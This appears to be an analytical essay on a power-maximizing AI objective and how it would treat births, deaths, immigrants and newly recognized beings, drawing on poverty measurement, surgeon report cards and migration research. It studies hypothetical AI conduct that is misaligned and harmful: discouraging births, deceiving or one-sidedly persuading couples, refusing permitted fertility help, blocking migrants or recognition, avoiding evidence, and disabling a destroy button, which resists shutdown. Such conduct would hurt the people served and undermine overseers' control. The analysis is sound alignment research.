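The published model doesn't settle how much power an infant or unborn person has, because its set of humans is fixed and each of them has at least 0 bits in every state. Taken literally, the model keeps a listed person in the sum after they die and never adds a child who is not on the list. Such a child would affect the AI's objective only by affecting listed people, for instance if the parents had less time for their own goals. The AI would have no direct reason to prevent the birth or to protect the child afterwards. The child would be in the same position as the bystander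 in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Any system meant to run for years would need some rule for updating the list.

Applying the formula for individual power to people who are not alive also gives odd results. If the list of goals contains "the door is open" and "it is raining", and both are true, a dead person has C = 1 for each and so has 1 bit of power. Because C depends on future outcomes, a listed child with an even chance of being born would have 2 bits less than one whose birth is certain, so the AI could raise the score by making a birth more likely. A designer would probably have to set the power of absent people by hand. The table gives the main options and the incentives that follow from the formula.

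| Treatment of people who are not alive | Effect of a birth | Effect of a death | The AI gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | Lowers the score | Raises it | Fewer people |
| List them at 0 bits | Raises it if the newborn has any power | Lowers it | More births among those listed, and longer lives |
| Leave out the unborn, keep the dead at 0 bits | Lowers it | Lowers it | Fewer births, and longer lives |
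| List them at some higher level c | Raises it if the newborn has more than c | Lowers it if the person had more than c | Births of people above c, and deaths of people below it |
| Never change the list | Only through effects on listed people | Lowers it | Longer lives for listed people |

In the rows that keep the dead at 0 bits, and in the last row, the death of someone who already had 0 bits changes nothing. Under the 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person with −3 bits would gain 3 bits by dying and moving to 0.

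### The mortality paradox

Economists encountered the problem of deaths when measuring poverty. The usual measures cover only the living, so when a poor person dies, measured poverty falls. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, argue that higher death rates among the poor should not count as progress against poverty. Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2012), in *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox*, use the term *mortality paradox* for the fall in measured poverty when poor people's chances of survival worsen.

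Whether a measure counts people who have died can affect real comparisons. In *Too Young to Die*, Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021) give the example of Botswana, where extreme poverty fell from 33.6 to 29.5 percent of the population between 1990 and 2000, while life expectancy dropped from 63.6 years to 45.6. A measure based only on the living shows the fall in poverty but not the fall in life expectancy.

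The soft minimum rises after a death for the same reason. People who read a misleading poverty statistic may notice its fault, but an AI that maximizes a score with the same fault would have a reason to exploit it.

In the first of its two steps, Kanbur and Mukherjee's repair keeps the dead in the population whose poverty is measured. This *relevant set* contains everyone born within the last normal lifespan, which they put at around 80 years, whether or not the person is still alive. For example, a society might always have one poor person and one rich person alive, with the poor living to 40, the rich living to 80, and a newborn replacing each person who dies. Half of the living are poor, but the relevant set also includes the poor person who died and would still have been under 80, so two-thirds of it is poor.

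The second step assigns an income to the dead, based on what they earned while alive. If the assigned income equals their former income, an early death leaves measured poverty unchanged. If it is lower, the death counts as a loss. In one example, 20 percent of the first society are poor and live to 50, while 15 percent of the second are poor and live to 30. The living poor in both societies have incomes exactly at the poverty line, and the dead are assigned an income of zero. With a normal lifespan of 100 years, the poor in the first society lose half of their years, which gives a poverty index of 20 × 0.5 = 10 percent. The poor in the second lose 70 percent of theirs, which gives a higher index of 15 × 0.7 = 10.5 percent, even though a smaller share of that society is poor.

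For an AI objective, this would mean keeping people in the sum until they would have turned 80 and choosing a level of power for those who died earlier. If the dead keep the power they had, the AI neither gains nor loses from a death. If their power drops to 0 bits, the AI loses. The soft minimum has one advantage over Kanbur and Mukherjee's measure, which never counts the early death of a rich person because a poverty measure ignores income above the poverty line. The soft minimum has no such line, so it also counts the death of a very powerful person when the dead drop to 0 bits.

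The repair depends on choices that are hard to defend. Kanbur and Mukherjee admit that changing the normal lifespan from 80 to 70 years could reverse the ranking of two populations. They also ask whether today's figures should count everyone who ever lived, including people who died in the Middle Ages. Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthière, in *FGT Old-Age Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox*, applied the repair to 2007 data on old-age poverty in 11 European economies. How much it changed measured poverty depended on the income they assigned to the dead and on how strongly the measure weighted the very poor.

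The soft minimum would be sensitive in the same way. At ξ = 1, a dead person adds 1 to the sum if the designer assigns them 0 bits and ½ if they are assigned 1 bit. At ξ = 10, the two contributions differ by a factor of about a thousand. The score therefore depends more on a number that nobody can observe as inequality aversion increases.

In their earlier paper, Lefebvre and colleagues propose a less arbitrary figure, the income at which a person would be indifferent between living on and dying. A counterpart for power would be the number of bits at which a person would be similarly indifferent. But to find it, the AI would have to know what people want, and Heitzig and Potham designed their robot to work without that knowledge.

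Baland and colleagues reject the idea of giving the dead an income. They argue that dead people cannot be deprived in any other way, so early death should be counted separately. They add the years people spend in poverty to the years lost to early death. In 2015, 705 million people in the developing world were poor, and premature deaths took 402 million years of life. If a lost year counts the same as a year in poverty, leaving out the deaths understates total deprivation by 36 percent. They argue that a lost year should count at least as much as a year in poverty, because otherwise keeping a poor person alive for another year would increase total deprivation.

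An AI objective could include years lost in the same way, alongside P. It would then need an exchange rate between years of life and bits of power, and that rate has no equally simple lower bound. The measures of power and years lost must also refer to the same population. Baland and colleagues compare three small societies, each with two newborns who are not poor and two one-year-olds. The one-year-olds are both poor in the first society, one poor and one dead in the second, and both dead in the third. An index that gives equal weight to the share of the living who are poor and the share of all those born who are dead is 0.25 for the first society, 0.29 for the second and 0.25 for the third. By this index, replacing one poor child with a dead one makes a society worse, but replacing the other as well makes it better again. An objective that averaged power over the living and added a penalty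 for deaths could go wrong in a similar way.

Plain maximin does not work with the repair if the dead are counted as having 0 bits of power. One early death keeps the minimum at 0 until that person would have turned 80, and in a large population someone else will always have died early by then. The AI would then have no reason to help any living person. The soft minimum avoids this problem because people who are already dead add the same amount to the sum whatever the AI does next.

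None of these repairs covers the unborn. Kanbur and Mukherjee's relevant set starts at birth, and they base a dead person's income on the life that person led. Someone who was never born has no birth date from which to count 80 years and no past income or power to carry forward. In an AI objective, keeping the dead on the list at 0 bits also makes some births count as worse. A child who dies at 5 would add 1 to the sum every year for another 75 years, whereas under the old rule the term disappeared at death. An AI with the repaired objective would have a reason to keep that child alive, and an additional reason to prefer that a child with poor chances of survival not be born.

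A World Bank working paper, *Integrating Mortality into Poverty Measurement through the Poverty Adjusted Life Expectancy Index* (2022), bases its index on the life a person can expect. The index always gives additional years of life a positive value, and a single parameter sets the trade-off between poverty and mortality. Unlike the inverse sum, a lifetime measure of power built this way would not count a longer life as worse. It would show how good a life a newborn can expect, but not whether it is better for more people to be born into such lives.

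## Whether a lower score would lead an AI to resist births

A birth that lowers the score gives an AI a reason to act only if the AI could prevent it and the score would then be higher overall. The argument that an AI would resist births therefore needs five premises:

1. The AI counts the child from birth, and expects to do so when it compares its options.
2. The child's power is below the critical level, so counting the child lowers the score.
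3. The AI can make the birth more or less likely.
4. Nothing else the AI counts, such as the parents' freedom to choose, makes up for the loss.
5. The AI maximizes hard enough for the remaining difference to affect what it does.

If all five hold, the AI will tend to choose actions that make the birth less likely.

### Foreseeing the child

Suppose a household robot adds a baby to its list of people on the day the baby comes home, but until then forecasts the score for the two parents alone. Preventing the birth would not improve that forecast, so the robot has no incentive to do it. The incentive arises only if the robot's forecasts include the child among the people it will count.

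An AI could also learn the incentive without forecasting anything. The robot in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment learned by trial and error from rewards. If developers trained such a system in thousands of simulated households and updated its list of people after each birth, its reward would drop every time a baby arrived. It could then learn to avoid whatever usually comes before a birth. Leaving future children out of the AI's forecasts would therefore not prevent this if the training rewards include them.

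The second premise always holds under the soft minimum. Under maximin, it holds when the child has less power than everyone already counted. The loss can still be tiny if the measure discounts later goals only mildly.

### From withheld help to coercion

An AI could influence births through ordinary tasks, such as answering questions about fertility treatment, scheduling clinic appointments, or drafting a housing budget. Heitzig and Potham don't discuss births, but two of their predictions are closely related.

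The robot is expected to be careful with dangerous tools. Giving someone a tool raises that person's power now but may lower it later if they hurt themselves, so the robot hands the tool over only if it thinks harm is very unlikely. It is even more reluctant when the tool could hurt others, because it is averse to inequality. Offering a couple fertility treatment similarly raises their power at first, but lowers the total score when a child with little power is born. The robot can't assume that the couple won't use the treatment, since they asked for it in order to have a child.

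Heitzig and Potham also predict that the robot might mislead people about each other's intentions. If two partners each want a child only if the other does, the robot could let each think the other is reluctant. They suggest penalizing the robot for any gap between what people expect of each other and what the robot itself predicts. This would discourage this deception, but it wouldn't stop the robot from giving an accurate but very one-sided account of the risks of pregnancy.

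Mild conduct of this kind is more likely than coercion because it takes less power from the parents. Making a couple infertile lowers their power by removing a goal they could have attained. Steering only people who have no particular wish about children leaves "have a child" as attainable as before for anyone who pursues it. Some ways of reducing births add power. Reliable contraception makes "have no child" easier to attain and also prevents unplanned births, so the AI would favour it for two reasons, one of which most people would share.

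Changing what people want gains the AI little in the published design, because every possible goal counts, whether or not anyone has it. But Heitzig and Potham describe a variant in which the AI gradually learns people's goals and gives likely goals more weight. In that variant, a person who can no longer have a child loses 1 bit if the AI thinks they are as likely to want one as not, but only 0.15 bits if it thinks the chance is one in ten. An AI could therefore persuade people not to want children and then remove the option with less than a sixth of the original loss.

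### What the choice to have children is worth

The most serious objection to the whole argument is that people can choose to have children, so an AI that prevented it would take power from the parents. We can use the published formula to calculate how much this protects them. The figures below are not Heitzig and Potham's. They use ξ = 1 and treat the parents' choice and the child's life as equally long.

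Suppose each parent can decide whether to have children independently of everything else in their life. Each goal they could already attain then has two versions, one with a child and one without, which adds 1 bit. Each parent has 10 bits with the choice and 9 without it. If the AI removes the choice, the parents add 2 × 2^(−9) = 2^(−8) to the sum. If it leaves them the choice, they add half as much, 2^(−9), but a child with I bits adds another 2^(−I) if it is born.

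Leaving the choice open therefore improves the parents' part of the sum by 2^(−9). If a birth is certain to follow, the AI prefers to leave the choice open only if the child has more than 9 bits. If the chance of a birth is one half, the child needs more than 8 bits, because the AI counts only half of the child's term. The table applies the same rule to the infants from the earlier calculations.

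| Yearly discount factor | Child's power at birth (bits) | The AI leaves the choice open if the chance of a birth is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.4 | anything up to 100 percent |
| 0.95 | 7.0 | below about 26 percent |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | below about 3 percent |
| Infant fixed at 0 bits | 0 | below about 0.2 percent |

The robot's estimate of that chance may be far from the truth. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham have the robot average over all possible goals with equal weight. Habits aside, it would put the chance of a birth at about one half even in a country where hardly anybody wants children. The choice then stays open only in the first row of the table.

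People unaffected by the choice drop out of the comparison, so the result is the same for a couple living alone and for a couple among billions. It also doesn't depend on the parents having 10 bits. If adults have A bits with the choice and a birth is certain, the child needs more than A − 1 bits. A child who will have an adult's power at 20 meets this condition if the discount takes away less than 1 bit, which requires a discount factor above about 0.983 a year, however powerful adults are.

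The reply is much stronger for parents with very few choices. If their only choice is whether to have a child, they have 1 bit of power with that choice and 0 without it, and the AI leaves the choice open for any child who would have more than 0 bits. The same protection for a person's last choice led Heitzig and Potham to set ξ at 1.

The assumption that each parent can decide alone gives the choice a generous value. Heitzig and Potham average over other people's possible goals when they estimate what a person can attain. If both partners must agree, and each is equally likely to want a child or not, a parent who wants one has only an even chance of getting one. The choice is then worth 0.32 bits to each parent instead of 1. If a birth were certain, the child would need about 10.3 bits, which is more than the parents have. But requiring both partners to agree also lowers the chance of a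 birth to one in four, which reduces the threshold to 8.3 bits, close to the earlier result for even odds.

Assuming that the choice lasts as long as the child's life also overstates what the parents lose. Their extra bit disappears once they have decided, while the child stays in the sum for decades. Even if the parents keep the bit for 20 years, leaving the choice open improves their part of the sum by only 0.039, while a child with a discount factor of 0.99 who lives to 80 adds 0.083. If the AI also discounts later human power by 5 percent a year, the parents' figure falls to 0.025 and the child's to 0.023, so leaving the choice open scores slightly higher. A child who is nearly as powerful as an adult from birth can therefore still count as a loss, depending on how far ahead the AI looks.

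Under maximin, the parents' loss counts only if they are among the worst off. If the weakest person elsewhere has 5 bits, taking 1 bit from each parent leaves the minimum at 5, while a child with 3.9 bits would lower it. The AI would therefore remove the parents' choice to have a child. If somebody already has 0 bits, the minimum is 0 either way, and the AI has no reason to prevent the birth or to respect the parents' wishes.

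Besides the parents' choice, the power people give each other could also make up for the loss. An adult with 10 bits who joins the village of 1,000 adds 1/1,024 to the sum. The others make up for this if the newcomer enables each of them to attain about one more goal beyond their current 1,024. A nurse or a teacher might easily do that much. An infant with 0 bits adds more to the sum than all the villagers together, so no benefit to them could make up for it in the same year. The infant's later contributions would have to outweigh the early loss.

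Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate how people affect one another's power, so they give no estimate of this benefit. The benefit may also shrink as AI improves. An ageing village without children needs somebody to run the clinic and repair the roofs, but if machines can do this work, the older villagers' power no longer depends on there being young people.

### Helping infants instead

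An AI that aims to reduce the number of powerless people could try to make infants more powerful. This would often be worthwhile, because increasing a child's power from 0 bits to 5 removes 31/32 of the child's term from the sum. Preventing the birth removes the whole term but usually takes some power from the parents, so helping the child can be the better option if the AI can give infants nearly as much power as adults.

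How much power an AI could give an infant is less clear. Offering more options does little for someone who can't choose reliably. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person with a reliability of β = 3 gets about 2.4 bits from a menu of the best size. At β = 1, no menu gives more than about 0.1 bits. The AI could also commit to responding to an infant's signals, for example by bringing food after one kind of cry and a blanket after another. This might add one or two bits, but the infant's term would still be much larger than an adult's.

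Most of an infant's power has to come from goals it can reach later in life. The AI can raise that power by improving the child's chances of survival and schooling, or by helping the child gain adult abilities sooner. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, gaining them a year sooner adds 0.3 bits. Heitzig and Potham mention that their robot may have a reason to seek situations in which people choose more reliably. With a child, this could mean teaching patiently or rushing the child through childhood.

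The AI can advise a couple against having a child and still devote itself to the child if they have one, because the same large term in its objective gives it a reason to do both. Its later devotion doesn't make the earlier advice any less biased, and that devotion depends on the objective continuing to count people after they die.

### How hard the AI maximizes

Heitzig and Potham's robot maximizes softly, picking each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's expected long-term score and β sets how strictly the robot maximizes. The odds between two actions are therefore 2^(βd), where d is the difference in their scores. With β = 5, the value in the gridworld experiment, a difference of 1 bit gives odds of 32 to 1, and 0.01 bits gives odds of about 1.04 to 1.

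The next table shows the odds that an AI with β = 5 would choose to prevent a birth when it could do so, for instance by steering the parents, without taking any power from them. It assumes that the difference in P lasts and so carries over to the long-term score.

| Situation | Difference in score (bits) | Odds in favour of preventing the birth or births |
|---|---|---|
| Two parents with 10 bits, newborn with 0 | 9.0 | over 30 trillion to 1 |
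| Village of 1,000, newborn with 0 bits | 1.02 | 34 to 1 |
| Village of 1,000, newborn with 9.4 bits | 0.0022 | 1.01 to 1 |
| Whole world, one newborn with 0 bits | 0.00000001 | practically even |
| Whole world, policy that prevents 10 percent of births | 0.14 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Whole world, policy that prevents half of births | 0.92 | 24 to 1 |

Soft maximization removes the incentive to resist a birth that hardly changes the score, but it does little when the difference is large. An AI that counts the whole world would be nearly indifferent to one couple's fertility treatment but would strongly prefer a policy that halved the birth rate. An AI that counts only one household would almost always resist a single birth if it gave newborns 0 bits.

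An AI that is nearly indifferent to a single birth is also nearly indifferent to rescuing someone already alive, because raising one person from 0 bits to 10 improves the world's score by the same 0.00000001 bits. If its designers make β large enough for it to care about individuals, the incentive to prevent individual births returns, because soft maximization doesn't distinguish a birth from any other change of the same size.

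Some designs would use the score as a limit while the AI pursues another task. Heitzig and Potham mention the rule that long-term human power must not decrease, and they warn that the AI might have no available action that satisfies it. If every birth lowers the score, an assistant under this rule could refuse to help a couple conceive even though it isn't trying to maximize anything. Setting the minimum well below the present score would allow births, but it would also allow some loss of power among the living.

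### Häyry's argument against having children

The philosopher Matti Häyry used maximin to argue against having children in *A rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome* (2004). He starts from the rule that one should avoid any option whose worst realistic outcome is worse than the alternative's. He gives having no child a value of zero, because nobody is harmed or benefited. A child's life may be good, neutral or bad. Since a bad life is possible and would be worse than zero, he concludes that having children is irrational. As evidence that some lives are bad, he points to people who sued their parents or doctors because they believed they would have been better off never having been born.

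Häyry's rule compares the possible lives of one child, whereas maximin in an AI objective compares people with one another. The rule considers only the worst of those lives, however unlikely, and ignores the parents' interests. Søren Holm (2004), in *Why it is not strongly irrational to have children*, replied that it can be rational to accept a low probability of the worst outcome, and that Häyry's conclusion requires maximin to be the only criterion of rationality. The rule would forbid many ordinary activities, since a walk to the shops can end in a fatal accident and staying at home usually doesn't.

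BMJ's *Children into this world?* (2022), a blog post, defends a weaker version that does not demand avoiding every tiny risk. It argues that people who base the decision to have a child on the child's quality of life, and who believe climate change would make that quality unacceptably low, should not have children by their own standards. This version depends on a prediction, so someone more hopeful about the future can reject it.

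Holm's objection has less force against the soft minimum, which takes probabilities into account. Every child also starts out without power, so a newborn's lack of power is not a remote possibility. But the soft minimum can still give a small risk a lot of weight. Suppose a child will have 9.4 bits at birth, except for a 1 percent chance of a condition that leaves it at 0 bits for life. On average, the child adds as much to the sum as one who is sure to have 6.4 bits. In the parents' case with a certain birth, a risk of about 1 in 2,000 would be enough for the AI to close the choice. The AI would most strongly resist births to couples with a higher risk of having a severely disabled child.

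The two arguments also rest on different assumptions about not existing. Häyry assigns an unborn person a value of zero. Doing the same in an AI objective that used the 2026 formula would remove its incentive to prevent births. Häyry's argument requires only that some lives are worse than nothing, whereas the soft minimum leaves the unborn out of the sum and counts every birth as a loss.

Häyry proposes that counsellors could tell prospective parents that, according to at least one philosopher, it would be all right to have no children, but he doesn't suggest that anyone should prevent births. In *Are some controversial views in bioethics Juvenalian satire without irony?* (2022), he calls this proposal a genuine suggestion with non-serious wording. He also considers reproduction immoral because it causes avoidable suffering, but he doesn't reproach parents, partly because that would only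 make them unhappy. His restraint comes from convictions that are separate from maximin. An AI whose only aim was the score would be restrained only by the power that parents lose, and persuasion, honest or dishonest, may reduce their power very little.

### Surgeons who avoid the sickest patients

The published experiments keep the population fixed, so the evidence on whether anyone acts on such an incentive comes from people whose results depend on whom they serve. In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass operations, and in 1992 it added each surgeon's rate. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These report cards allowed patients to find better surgeons but also gave surgeons a reason to avoid patients who were likely to die.

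Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied elderly Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in treatment in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with changes in other states over the same years. The number of bypass operations rose in the two states, but surgery shifted from sicker patients to healthier ones. Patients and hospitals were also better matched. Overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. A summary by the University of Bristol adds that hospitals gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover.

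In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. In the same survey, 59 percent of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Other studies, mostly from New York, found that the report cards greatly improved care. But if surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate among those they operate on can fall even while more people die overall. To avoid this problem, Dranove and colleagues studied everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, since these patients arrive as emergencies whatever surgeons prefer. Their result holds only if the two states did not differ from the others in some unrelated way during those years. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select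 patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) also points out that patients choose surgeons while surgeons choose patients, which makes the two effects hard to separate. But patients moving between hospitals would not by itself explain why sicker heart attack patients as a group became less likely to have the operation.

Dranove and colleagues mention that schools also have report cards, whose results depend on the pupils as well as the teaching. A school could in principle raise its average by keeping weak pupils out of the test.

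The surgeons' case supports only part of the argument about AI. It shows that professionals who are scored on the people they serve can turn away those who would lower their score, even when they have a duty of care. However, surgeons had reputations and incomes to protect, and an AI would act on its score for different reasons. Researchers could also count the patients whom surgeons refused and measure what happened to them, because those patients already existed. If an AI talked a couple out of having a child, there would be no comparable record, and a regulator would have to look for the effect in birth rates, which change for many other reasons.

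Although both states adjusted their death rates for how ill the patients were, surgeons still had a reason to be selective because they could see risks the data did not capture. An AI objective could make a similar correction by comparing each person's power with what is normal for their age, so that a typical newborn would not count as weak. But the AI might know more about a couple's prospects than the correction takes into account, and it would then still gain by discouraging births it expects to turn out worse than average.

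## Immigrants and newly recognized beings

Immigration and recognition are simpler than birth in one way, because a person waiting at a border, or an animal or machine whose standing people dispute, exists whatever the AI does. The newcomer has one level of power before joining and another afterwards, so nobody has to decide how much power to assign to someone who was never born. As with a birth, though, the score can fall even when nobody has lost any power.

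### An outsider who would gain by moving

Suppose a country has three members with 10, 8 and 7 bits of power. An outsider has 3 bits but would have 5 after moving in, and could then attain four times as many goals. The move would not change the members' power.

| Whose power the AI counts | Measure | Outsider stays out | Outsider moves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members only | Minimum | 7 | 5 |
| Members only | P at ξ = 1 | 6.30 | 4.51 |
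| Everyone | Minimum | 3 | 5 |
| Everyone | P at ξ = 1 | 2.86 | 4.51 |

Once the outsider has moved in, both scopes cover the same four people and give the same score. The scores differ only if the outsider stays abroad, because the members-only AI ignores the 3 bits the outsider has there. It therefore treats a move that helps one person and harms nobody as a loss. If the AI maximizes as softly as the robot in the gridworld experiment (β = 5) and the difference lasts, the odds are about 500 to 1 that a members-only AI refuses the outsider and about 300 to 1 that an AI that counts everyone admits them.

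Counting only members also rewards departures. If the member with 7 bits moves abroad and ends up with 4, the members' minimum rises from 7 to 8. If the AI counts everyone, the same move lowers P by about half a bit, and the minimum stays at 3 because the outsider is still the weakest person.

A universal scope therefore removes the incentive to refuse people simply because they are weak. It doesn't commit the AI to open borders, since raising the outsider to 5 bits at home would be just as good. But it can require members to give up a lot of power. At ξ = 1, admitting the outsider would raise the score even if admission reduced all three members to 4.9 bits. Under maximin, admission would raise the score as long as everyone ended up with more than 3 bits.

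### When an AI could count everyone

Few states would want to buy such a system. Shulman and Bostrom observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that states are generally more generous to their own citizens than to foreigners, even when the foreigners are poorer and would benefit more. A firm has even less reason to pay for an AI that works to help strangers.

A state might accept a universal scope if it applied only to Heitzig and Potham's rule that long-term human power must not decrease. An AI working for the country in the example could still refuse the outsider, because refusal leaves everyone's score at 2.86. But it could not expel them a year after admitting them, because that would lower the score from 4.51 back to 2.86.

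The country could also give outsiders less weight than members. Suppose an outsider's term in the sum has a weight of 0.1, which rises to 1 on entry. At ξ = 1, admission then improves the score only if the outsider gains more than 3.3 bits, so the AI still refuses someone who would gain 2 bits. Keeping the weight at 0.1 after the move removes the incentive to refuse, but the newcomer's term then permanently has a tenth of the weight of a neighbour's.

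Another possibility is to count people from the day they apply for a visa. The AI would then have no reason to refuse a weak applicant, since it counts them either way. However, the application itself would lower the score from 6.30 to 2.86, and admission would recover only part of the loss. The AI would therefore score highest by preventing the outsider from applying, perhaps by making the form hard to find.

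To avoid this, the scope has to include everyone whose power the AI's options could affect, whether or not they have been in contact with it. For a border agency, that is a large part of the world, and the AI would have to estimate most people's power from very little information. If it mistakenly believed that the outsider already had 6 bits of power at home, it would count a move to a life with 5 as a loss.

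### Following people instead of places

Economic statistics have a similar fault. A migrant drops out of one country's figures and enters another's, as the page *income per natural* on the advocacy site Open Borders explains. *Income per Natural* (Clemens and Pritchett, 2008) proposed measuring the mean annual income of everyone born in a country, wherever they live now. A Salvadoran who moves abroad and earns more therefore raises the figure for El Salvador.

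A passage quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Income Per Natural* reports that almost 43 million people live in a group of countries whose income per natural is 50 percent higher than their output per resident. For 1.1 billion people, the difference is more than 10 percent. The blogger found the statistic interesting but doubted that it should change how people think about development.

An AI could count people by country of birth in the same way. In the example, an AI serving the outsider's home country would still count the emigrant, whose power would rise from 3 bits to 5. An AI serving the destination would count only its own three people, whose power would not change, so neither AI would have a reason to block the move. If every country had such an AI, each person in the world would be in exactly one AI's scope and would stay in it after moving.

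This arrangement is weak because the AI with the most influence over an immigrant's life wouldn't count them. It could take power from the immigrant whenever that helped somebody born in the country. It would have to count the immigrant's children if they were born there, so it might resist those births.

### Admitting people without counting them

Many countries admit foreign workers without giving them the rights of citizens. Ruhs and Martin (2008), in *Numbers vs. Rights*, argued that countries that give low-skilled migrant workers more rights tend to admit fewer of them. The proposed reason is that a low-paid worker who can claim housing and unemployment benefits costs the host country more. An AI that must count every newcomer is in a similar position, because each weak person it admits lowers its score.

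Ruhs (2017), in *Labor immigration policies in high-income countries*, compared 77 labour immigration programmes in 33 countries as they stood in 2009. He scored each programme from 0 to 1 for openness, using twelve indicators such as quotas and job-offer requirements, and did the same for 23 legal rights. Excluding programmes only for the most highly skilled, he found that more open programmes granted fewer rights.

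Part of this pattern reflects differences between political systems. The sample included four Gulf monarchies and Singapore, which were more open than the democracies on average and restricted migrants' rights more. Once Ruhs controlled for political system, the trade-off was no longer statistically significant for rights overall. It remained for social rights, such as access to public health care and social housing, though it was weaker in democracies. Ruhs calls the study exploratory because it covers a single year, measures laws rather than practice, and cannot show that openness causes restrictions or the reverse.

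Cummins and Rodriguez's *Is There a Numbers vs. Rights Trade-off in Immigration Policy?* (2009) had earlier compared migrant numbers with three other sets of data on migrants' rights and found no systematic correlation. According to their *A Rejoinder to Ruhs* (2010), Ruhs replied that the migrant numbers did not single out people admitted for work. That objection seems fair, since his claim concerns labour programmes, but it also means that the trade-off may not hold for immigration in general.

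Migrants can be better off with restricted rights than if they were excluded. Ruhs writes in *The Price of Rights*, a summary of his book for the Oxford Human Rights Hub, that some sending countries have rejected equal rights for their citizens abroad because they expect equality to reduce the number of workers admitted. The economist Glen Weyl applies the argument to global inequality in *The Openness-Equality Trade-Off in Global Redistribution* (2014). The Gulf states pay migrants far less than natives but far more than they could earn at home. Weyl calculates that if the rich countries of the OECD copied Gulf migration policy, global inequality would fall by more than if they eliminated all inequality among their own residents. The New Republic's *A Radical Solution to Global Income Inequality* puts the effect at about twice as much if they took in migrants at Qatar's rate relative to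 the size of their economies. Current migration has only a modest effect, according to Brookings' *migration as a way to reduce global inequality*, because movement between rich countries offsets some of the gains.

In the three-member country, a members-only AI that didn't have to count guest workers would admit the outsider if their work raised any member's power even slightly. The outsider's power would rise from 3 bits to 5, just as under a universal scope. But the outsider would have no protection once inside, because the AI would accept a fall from 5 bits to 1 if it helped a member.

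In *The Openness-Rights Trade-off in Labour Migration, Claims to Membership, and Justice*, Bertram (2018) criticizes the case for restricting migrants' rights, mainly as made in economist Branko Milanovic's proposal for two or three legal levels of citizenship. Bertram considers it speculative that voters would accept more migrants if migrants had fewer rights. For instance, British people often complained that workers from the European Union were willing to work harder for less, and a weaker legal position would hardly change that.

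Bertram's main objection is moral. He imagines a misanthrope in a castle who hears a freezing hiker at the gate. The misanthrope knows he can bring himself to open the door only if he may then abuse the hiker. The hiker would be better off inside than dead, but the misanthrope can't claim that he is obliged to offer those terms, because the only obstacle to better ones is his own unwillingness. Bertram argues that a democracy can't treat its own unjust attitudes as an external constraint either. But he accepts that some limits, such as temporary visas, may be permissible if states have a right to control migration.

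The same objection applies to designers who give an AI a members-only scope. Admitting newcomers lowers the score because the designers chose that scope, so they can't cite the lower score as a reason why newcomers must accept less.

### Two reasons to resist recognition

The AI may have to divide its help differently when people recognize a new kind of being, even though nobody crosses a border. Suppose the AI helps three members who have 10, 8 and 7 bits of power, and a being outside its scope has 1 bit. If people recognize the being, the AI will give it enough help to reach 4 bits, and each member will lose one bit.

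| Whose power the AI counts when it compares the options | Minimum without recognition | Minimum with recognition | The AI's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever is in the scope at the time | 7 | 4 | Resists |
| The present members, whatever happens | 7 | 6 | Resists |
| The members and the being, whatever happens | 1 | 4 | Welcomes it |

In the first row, the AI resists recognition because it adds a weak being to the calculation. It would resist even if recognition left the existing members no worse off. As with births, a system could also learn this tendency from its training rewards. The AI would favour removing weak members from the scope for the same reason it favours their departure.

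In the second row, the AI resists recognition because it expects its future effort to go to someone it does not count now. A planner would reason this way if it judged every future by its effects on those it counts now. Such an AI would not object to recognition that changed nobody's treatment. It would also resist attempts to remove an existing member's protection, which is an advantage.

The two reasons depend on opposite assumptions about how the AI evaluates a change to its own objective, so a designer who removes the first by holding the present scope fixed in every comparison creates the second. Both disappear only if the AI already counts the being when it compares the options.

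Heitzig and Potham analyse a related conflict in which a robot controls whether a person can pause or destroy it. In one example, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button working if the chance of being paused is below about 1 in 11 per step, but it disables the destroy button unless destruction is very unlikely, because destruction would end its help permanently. Permanently widening the group the AI counts would also take help away from the present members for good. An AI that counted only them might therefore accept a trial period of recognition but resist an irrevocable law.

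Blocking recognition would not take away any one member's power to decide the question, because nobody can decide a vote among millions alone. This differs from the case of having a child, where the parents' own choice gave some protection against blocking. If the AI averages over what the other voters might want, as Heitzig and Potham propose, each person has about an even chance of getting the result they prefer. With ζ = 2, the two possible results contribute ¼ each, for a total of ½, while a settled question would contribute 1. Leaving the matter to a vote therefore lowers everyone's measured power by one bit. The AI would do better on its objective by settling the question in advance, and it could settle it against the newcomer.

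Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could also measure the power of groups to attain collective goals. Such a measure could credit the voters as a group with the power to decide who counts.

### Who decides the scope

Designers could specify in advance whose power counts or leave the AI to infer it. If they supply a fixed list or definition, the AI cannot change it by reasoning, but it can still influence the people who revise it. For example, an AI that assists with research on animal cognition could recommend experiments that are unlikely to find anything.

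If the AI infers the scope from evidence, it might count only the beings it currently believes to qualify while it is unsure about others. Evidence that a weak being qualifies would then lower its score, so it would gain by not looking for such evidence. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world, or "wishful thinking". This could also affect the AI's beliefs about who qualifies.

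Alternatively, the AI could treat a being's status as an unknown fact and weight the being's term by the probability that it qualifies. If the being with 1 bit has a 10 percent chance of qualifying, it adds 0.05 to the expected sum when ξ and the exponents for time and risk are all 1. Evidence may raise or lower this figure, but the expected change is zero, and better information lets the AI choose better actions. The AI therefore has no reason to avoid the evidence.

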